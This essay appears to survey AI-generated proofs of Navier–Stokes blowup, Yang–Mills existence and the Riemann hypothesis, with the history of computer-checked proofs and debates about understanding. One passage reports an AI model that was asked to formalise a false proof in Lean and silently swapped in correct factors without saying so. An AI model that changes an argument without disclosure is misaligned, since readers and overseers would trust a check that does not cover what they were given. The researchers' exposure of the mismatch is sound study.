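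Someone who only wants to know whether Navier–Stokes solutions can blow up can therefore study the final statement and its definitions and skip the proof, though they won't learn why the theorem is true.

### "Not written for humans"

Two weeks after the announcement, mathematicians were still struggling with the paper. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, said that the Lean code had passed its check and that mathematicians seemed to agree the proof was correct. But he thought the paper was "not written for humans" and didn't teach them much yet. It didn't show which parts were important, which were routine, or how an idea in one place was used in another.

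Buckmaster called it "a terribly written paper". He had a quarrel with OpenAI, but he was also unhappy with the heavily AI-influenced papers that he and Alpöge had just released on related equations.

Three weeks before the announcement, Terence Tao had described this problem in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), an essay based on a lecture he gave in July. He argues that solving a problem has several stages. Somebody has to find a proof, and somebody has to verify it. Then people have to explain it clearly, other mathematicians have to absorb it into their own work, and eventually it should enter textbooks in its best form. He calls the later stages "proof digestion". AI has sped up the first two stages much more than the others, so he expects correct proofs to pile up faster than people can digest them.

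Tao also explains how a polished proof can be hard to learn from. When a human author has struggled with a step, the text usually contains signs of it, such as an apology, an unusually careful lemma or a paragraph the author has obviously rewritten several times. Readers can use these signs to see where to slow down. AI writing can make the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones. Gómez-Serrano made a very similar complaint.

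Tao's rule of thumb is that nobody should publish a result unless its authors can give a clear, expert-level talk about it. He would regard a proof that no human can explain as incomplete, even if a computer has verified it. That seems right if the aim is understanding, but other people can use a theorem before anyone understands its proof, and waiting to publish delays that use.

Cao, Chi and Nie (2026) did so within weeks in *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup*. They took an ordinary smooth flow, smoothly reduced its velocity to zero in one region, and put a rescaled copy of OpenAI's blowup there. The two flows don't touch, so neither disturbs the other. The result is a blowup close to any given smooth flow, with the same starting velocity. The argument relies on OpenAI's blowup fitting inside a limited region and needing only a smooth force. It doesn't depend on how the ripples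 work.

### Did Lean check the same proof?

Gómez-Serrano and others had inferred that the paper was correct because the Lean code was. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, published in early October, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that this doesn't follow. An AI system that turns a written proof into Lean succeeds if the code proves the theorem, even if the code's reasoning differs from the paper's.

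They demonstrated this with a simple example. The expression x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof of this that begins by factorising the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². This is wrong, because at x = 0 the expression is 1 and the factorised version is −1. When they asked the model to write the proof in Lean, it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and the code passed. Anyone who assumed the Lean check applied to the original argument would have believed a false proof.

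They then found two places where OpenAI's Lean code differs from its paper. One is a lemma about undoing an operation on a function. To control a certain number of derivatives of the result, the lemma requires four more derivatives of the original function in the paper and five more in the Lean code.

This difference looks harmless. The paper splits the function into waves, and its four extra derivatives ensure that a wave of frequency n contributes at most about 1/n³. There are roughly n waves of each frequency, so the total is at most about the sum of 1/n², which is finite. The Lean code's fifth derivative lowers the bound on each wave to about 1/n⁴, which is smaller than necessary. The functions are smooth, so the extra derivative always exists.

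The other mismatch is more substantial and occurs in a part of the proof showing that a certain flow is the only possible one. The paper and the code use different inequalities to reach different bounds on the pressure. Both bounds serve the same purpose, but readers can't use the code to check whether the paper's bound is correct.

Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong. They prove that translating mathematical language faithfully is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This result is about translating every possible text, so people can still compare one paper with one piece of code. Bastounis and colleagues did so themselves, though they found it delicate and very slow.

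The Hindustan Times article *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. If so, the theorem is proved, but people trying to learn from the paper have to check its argument themselves. Kevin Buzzard, a Lean expert at Imperial College London, told a Royal Society meeting in late October that AI companies were doing only one part of the job.

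### Rewriting the proof for people

Lei and Ren released the first half of their account of the proof in September, within about three weeks of OpenAI's announcement, and the second half in November. They say they aimed to write a "readable and accessible" version, and they claim no original mathematical contribution.

The two halves of their version come to at least 280 pages, against 166 for OpenAI's paper. *A software infrastructure proposal for mathematical research with AI agents* (2026) repeats Tao's observation that AI agents tend to write much longer proofs than people would and rarely find the changes that would make those proofs readable. In this case, the human version is longer, partly because it includes roadmaps and explains how the pieces determine one another.

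Lei and Ren also changed some of the mathematics. OpenAI's paper reconstructs the pressure several times during each round of corrections, and they found that doing it once at the end is enough. They added a simpler model of the vortex's core, which explains why certain starting values for the flow work. Rewording the proof wouldn't have shown them that they could leave steps out. They apparently understood it well enough to answer new questions about it, which the manioc cooks and most of the wheel-builders couldn't do with their techniques.

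Mathematicians have traditionally given little credit for this kind of work. In *If math is more than proof*, a guest post on Tao's blog, Sanderson (2026) proposes that they reward an original "motivated explanation" much as they have rewarded new proofs. If computers can produce proofs that nobody understands, a proof no longer shows that its author has added to human understanding.

### Was the idea hard, or only the writing?

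The writing seems to have caused most of the delay. Lei and Ren needed no concept that specialists lacked, and they trace many of the main ingredients to earlier human work. Mathematicians already had a technique, called convex integration, that uses ripples to supply a required average push. The vortex strengthens its ripples under a condition that matches one researchers had found for the instability of column-shaped vortices. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had built blowups for related equations by using a large flow to amplify finer and finer ripples. OpenAI's proof uses its ripples differently, to keep a collapsing vortex consistent with the equations, but an expert could recognise the ingredients.

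Once a person has understood a proof of this kind, they can also explain its main ideas quickly to another expert. Alpöge and Buckmaster's own proof about the Euler equations contained a lot of AI work, and they had spent weeks rewriting it. On 8 September, Tao (2026) wrote that Buckmaster had explained some of the key ideas to him over the phone, which he called "a refreshing change from AI-based communication modalities". Tao knows the field extremely well, and even he apparently welcomed a conversation in place of AI-written text, but his experience is weak evidence of how well other people would have understood the explanation.

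The idea still wasn't easy. Even a careful human account runs to hundreds of pages, and the design of the vortex has many parts that have to fit together. Difficult proofs by people also take time to understand. Grigori Perelman posted his terse proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, and other mathematicians published full accounts only in 2006. Lei and Ren took about two months. They had an advantage over Perelman's readers because they knew from the Lean check that the theorem was true before they started.

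There is good evidence that a capable expert can understand the proof, but most mathematicians would need long training first, as they would for a human proof in the same area. This evidence doesn't show how many people now understand it, because Lei and Ren are only two people and they write for specialists.

Some people were more worried about what mathematicians would lose by getting the answer this way than about whether they could understand it. Five days before the announcement, Tao (2026) warned that a mostly AI-generated solution could spoil the Navier–Stokes problem as a source of further advances. He thought the problem's main value lay outside weather forecasting, where an answer would make little difference. He has compared automated problem-solving to digging up an archaeological site with an excavator, which may recover the treasure but destroys what surrounded it.

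Mathematicians still seem to be producing new work on the problem. On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger solution than OpenAI's, though Understanding AI reports that it got little attention because Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis the same day. A stronger theorem isn't by itself evidence that people understand the problem better, particularly since the pair have relied heavily on AI before.

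Mathematicians still don't know how the agents came up with this vortex. Human authors can help readers by describing their false starts and why they changed direction, but Tao points out that AI companies keep much of this information secret. Even if OpenAI published all 130 billion tokens, people would probably need another AI system to find the important parts.

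## Proofs checked by computer that no person has read

Lei and Ren could rewrite OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof because specialists can read 166 pages. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two regions sharing a border have the same colour. Their proof was too long for anyone to read, and mathematicians had to decide for the first time what to do with such a proof.

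### How a map problem became 2,000 cases

Suppose some maps need five colours, and take one with as few regions as possible. If one of its regions has only three neighbours, we can merge that region into a neighbour and colour the smaller map with four colours. When we put the region back, its neighbours use at most three colours, so we can give it a fourth. This colours the original map with four colours, so the smallest map that needs five can't contain such a region.

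Mathematicians call an arrangement of regions reducible if an argument like this rules it out. The rest of the proof is a list of arrangements, and every map must contain at least one of them. If every arrangement on the list is reducible, no smallest five-colour map can exist.

A short list is easy to find. If three regions meet at every corner of a map, and the area outside the map counts as a region, then subtracting each region's number of sides from 6 gives numbers that always add up to 12. On a cube, for example, each of the six faces has four sides, and 6 × 2 = 12. Since the total is positive, some region must have five sides or fewer. In 1879, Alfred Kempe thought he had shown that all these cases were reducible. Mathematicians believed him for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found a mistake in the case with five sides.

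Appel and Haken replaced that one case with nearly 2,000 larger arrangements. The largest sat inside a ring of 14 regions, which has 199,291 essentially different colourings. A computer spent over 1,000 hours showing that the arrangements were reducible. People showed by hand, in hundreds of pages of diagrams, that every map contains one of them.

### Tymoczko and "Simon says"

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that accepting the computer-assisted proof of the four color theorem meant changing what counts as a proof. Mathematicians can normally survey a proof, which means checking it step by step. Nobody had surveyed the computer's part of this one. People believed it because they trusted the machine and its program, and Tymoczko thought this made the theorem rest partly on experiment.

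Tymoczko compared the computer proof of the four-color theorem with an imaginary case on Mars. A brilliant mathematician called Simon proves many theorems in the usual way, then starts announcing results with no support except that he has checked them. The other Martians trust him, and "Simon says" becomes an accepted reason in their papers. Tymoczko thought an appeal to a computer has the same form. We may have better reasons to trust the computer, but they are reasons about the machine, not about maps.

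Paul Teller replied that people need to survey a proof only to check it, and that a computer gives them another way to check. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out that ordinary proofs rely on experience too, since anyone who does a long multiplication in one trusts her own arithmetic. Kempe's proof also counts against Tymoczko, because it was wrong even though anyone could survey it.

These are good replies about whether we know the theorem is true, but they don't explain why four colours are enough. Appel and Haken did understand their strategy, however, which fits on a page. The unread part was a very long list of similar cases.

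### Formal proofs of old theorems

A sceptic could still suspect a bug in Appel and Haken's program. In the 1990s, Neil Robertson and three colleagues gave up trying to check the original proof and found their own, with only 633 arrangements. In 2005, Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof in a language called Coq, with help from Benjamin Werner. This proof covered the reasoning as well as the cases, so people no longer had to trust a program written specially for this theorem.

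The Kepler conjecture shows why mathematicians wanted computer-checked proofs. Johannes Kepler suggested in 1611 that no arrangement of equal-sized balls fills more space than a grocer's stack of oranges, which fills about 74%. Thomas Hales and his student Samuel Ferguson finished a proof in 1998 that relied on about three gigabytes of programs and data. After years of work, a panel of twelve referees reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not check it any further. Hales then led a team that completed a formal proof in 2014.

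Even proofs without huge calculations can lack readers. Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* describes how Peter Scholze asked specialists in formal proof to check one of his arguments in 2020. Nobody else knew the area well enough to vouch for it. The specialists confirmed the argument after half a year. Scholze, like Hales, understood his own argument before a computer checked it, but in the autumn of 2026 mathematicians received two proofs that nobody had understood before the computer check.

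### Did OpenAI prove the right theorem about Yang–Mills?

Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Its predictions are extremely accurate, but nobody had shown that the theory is mathematically sound without approximations. One of the Millennium Prize Problems is to prove this, which mathematicians call existence, and to prove that the theory has a mass gap, meaning its lightest particle has a mass above zero.

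On 26 October, OpenAI announced that a model had proved existence. It gave the details to a committee of five physicists led by David Gross but didn't publish them, which *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026) criticized at the time. Mint reports that the committee declared itself satisfied on 10 November. Its members had checked that about a million lines of Lean stated the right problem. They said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page proof in ordinary language.

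Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, disputes that Yang-Mills is the right problem. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, he quotes a passage in the official description that rules out "weak existence (compactness)" unless the solver also establishes properties of the result. A compactness argument shows that a limit exists without identifying it. For example, the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on has no limit, but because it stays between 0 and 1, some infinite selection of its terms must have one. Selecting all the zeros gives a limit of 0, while selecting all the ones gives a limit of 1.

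The same doubt arises with Yang–Mills theory, because mathematicians try to construct it as a limit of simpler approximations. According to Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim*, OpenAI says in its paper that it doesn't prove the limit is unique or that there is a mass gap.

Woit's objection could be right even if every line of the code is valid. Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten wrote the official description. Jaffe is on the committee, and Witten calls the proof a "very important milestone". Their views deserve weight, but Witten's praise doesn't settle whether the proof meets the condition Woit quotes.

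The committee has since released the text. Woit calls it "slop" in *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, though he accepts that in mathematics a Lean check of something new and important can make a badly written paper worth working through. The Yang–Mills proof may not need ideas that people lack. It builds on Tadeusz Balaban's work from the 1980s, and Witten thinks ten people like Balaban could have completed that work by the 1990s.

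### Seventeen million lines about prime numbers

The Riemann hypothesis is about how accurately we can estimate the number of primes below a given number. *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) uses one million as an example. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and a formula from Carl Friedrich Gauss estimates about 78,627, an error of 129. If the hypothesis is true, the error at a million must be below about 550, and a similar limit applies to every larger number. The limit grows only slightly faster than the number's square root.

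Bernhard Riemann showed in 1859 that these errors depend on where a function called zeta equals zero. Zeta equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. His hypothesis is that all its other zeros are complex numbers whose first part, the real part, is ½. On a map of the complex numbers, they would all lie on one vertical line.

Levent Alpöge released his proof on 20 November as about 17 million lines of Lean, with a four-page note. Alpöge writes that he guided the early work and that Anthropic's model Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, in an area where he has "little mastery". His timeline describes some of Claude's contributions by paraphrasing an AI-written summary that he warns might make no sense. He also gave the length of a written version as over 250,000 pages. Newspapers repeated the figure, but Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that he later called it a joke.

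On 21 November, the organisations behind Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof. According to Menow's *Claude face à Riemann*, they checked that the problem was correctly stated, the code compiled, the theorem proved was the expected one, and the proof was valid.

### What people still have to understand

Someone who wants to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true has to understand the statement and have good reason to trust the checker. The statement is short. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) reported a formal version in Mathlib over a year before the proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit Alpöge's argument. It amounts to the claim that if zeta is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is ½. It excludes 1 because zeta has no proper value there, but Lean gives every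 function a value everywhere. A reader also has to check the definition of zeta, which many mathematics students could do.

The checker needs only the rules for a valid step, which are the same for every line, so people don't have to understand more when a proof is longer. Reading Alpöge's code for eight hours a day, at ten seconds a line, would take over 16 years.

Checkers can have bugs, so the verifiers used several, written in different programming languages. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that two of them have formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof. An invalid argument could pass only if every checker wrongly accepted it.

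Most people who accept the theorem won't have read the checkers either. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in 1985 that relying on others in this way is normal. His example was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work or judged all the evidence. In his view, either a person can know something without having the evidence, by having good reason to trust those who do, or only the group as a whole knows it.

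Both descriptions assume that the evidence is spread among people. When Alpöge released his proof, much of the argument wasn't in anyone's head, so no group of people could put the reasons together. Tymoczko's point is stronger here than it was for the four-colour theorem, because people trusted a machine for the main ideas as well as the cases. However, anyone with a suitable computer can run a checker, while very few people could repeat Hardwig's physics experiment.

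People who can't run a proof checker still have to choose whom to trust. Singal (2026) describes in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman* how a physics graduate student's claim to have found a fatal flaw in a proof attracted wide attention, even though experts thought the proof held up. Many people who shared the claim probably couldn't assess it or the proof.

### What people had learned by December

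On 25 November, Luke Sernau and his colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, released two shorter versions. One has about 300,000 lines and is meant to be readable, and the other has about 76,000. At ten seconds a line, the 76,000-line version would take about 26 working days to read, though someone could read every line of the Lean code without understanding why it is there.

By the start of December, nobody had published a complete account that people had checked. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had written 265 pages with help from several AI systems, but Techno-Science reports that some intermediate results still lacked proofs that researchers could readily follow. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes two longer accounts, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages. AI did much of the work on both, and no independent person had reviewed either in full.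 The Lean check doesn't cover these texts, so they could contain the kind of mismatch that Hansen's team found in the Navier–Stokes paper.

The outline of the proof is already fairly clear. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) explains that it concerns a sum over primes, minus the sum's expected size. A zero to the right of the line where the real part is 1/2 would add a wave to this sum. If the zero's real part were 0.6, the wave's height near 10²⁰ would be roughly 10¹², compared with 10¹⁰ for a zero on the line. The proof shows that there are long stretches of numbers, arbitrarily far out, where the sum never rises much above the lower level. A larger wave would eventually have to exceed that level, so the zero can't exist. Zeros to the left of the line have mirror images on the right, so they are ruled out too.

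The hard part is proving the upper limit. According to Root.cz, a central idea is to construct objects that are highly divisible but can't be very large. A much simpler case shows how a limit on size also limits the number of primes. The first five primes multiply to 2,310, so a positive whole number below 1,000 can have at most four different prime factors.

To get enough divisibility, the proof chains together many theta lifts, each of which uses theta functions to turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Claude suggested how long the chain should be: about √X lifts for a sum that runs up to X, or about a thousand for a sum up to a million. Alpöge expects this to astonish other mathematicians.

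Mathematicians already knew about theta lifts. In March, Tao said that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas, according to Understanding AI. The early accounts suggest a new connection, which specialists should be able to learn. That is still a guess, because people can best explain the part that was already familiar. In *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, Holtz (2026) gives a short derivation but says that a crucial arithmetic bound is "not derived here".

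### The human rival

Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked on the problem for almost 12 years without AI. Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok* reports that Masullo had planned to spend another year on it. Page 522 of the draft contains a note reminding him to state and prove the main theorems about the zeros.

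Within about eight hours, several people had reported problems in the argument that they had found with the help of AI. TechRadar reported on 30 November that Masullo still had to address them. Alpöge has a proof that he can only partly explain, while Masullo can explain what he was trying to do but doesn't yet have a proof. His draft may still contain a good strategy.

### What is an unread proof worth?

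In *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, The Algorithmic Bridge quotes several mathematicians who think Alpöge released his proof too early. Maksym Radziwiłł says that mathematics is about asking "why?" and that this proof doesn't explain why. Andrew Granville calls the release "garbled" and thinks Alpöge should have written an intelligible account first. Brian Conrad, who had been helping Masullo, calls it outrageous to release a proof without fully understanding it.

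But people can use a theorem without knowing why it holds. Many published results assume the Riemann hypothesis or the more general version that Alpöge also proved. In 1976, for instance, Gary Miller devised a fast test for whether a number is prime, but it was certain to be right only if the general version was true. The new proof shows that the test is always right, so people can rely on the test as it stands without reading the proof. Mathematicians have since found a test that doesn't depend on the hypothesis, but it is slower.

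A checked proof can also be a good starting point for finding an explanation. Sernau's team could delete over 99% of the code and use a program to confirm that the rest still proved the theorem. Mochizuki's readers have no such check when they try to simplify his argument. This is a reasonable defence of releasing an unread proof, although Anthropic's own staff shortened it within five days and could have done so before the announcement.

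Radziwiłł's complaint may therefore be temporary. Tao notes that mathematicians at least have a human author to consult, but Alpöge can't yet answer questions about the parts he hasn't mastered. James Maynard thinks the proof could rank among the greatest results in mathematics once people properly understand it.

The Clay Mathematics Institute hasn't decided whether to award Alpöge the prize. It normally waits until a solution has been in print for two years and mathematicians generally accept it. Its president, Martin Bridson, says in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the rules date from "a pre-AI era".
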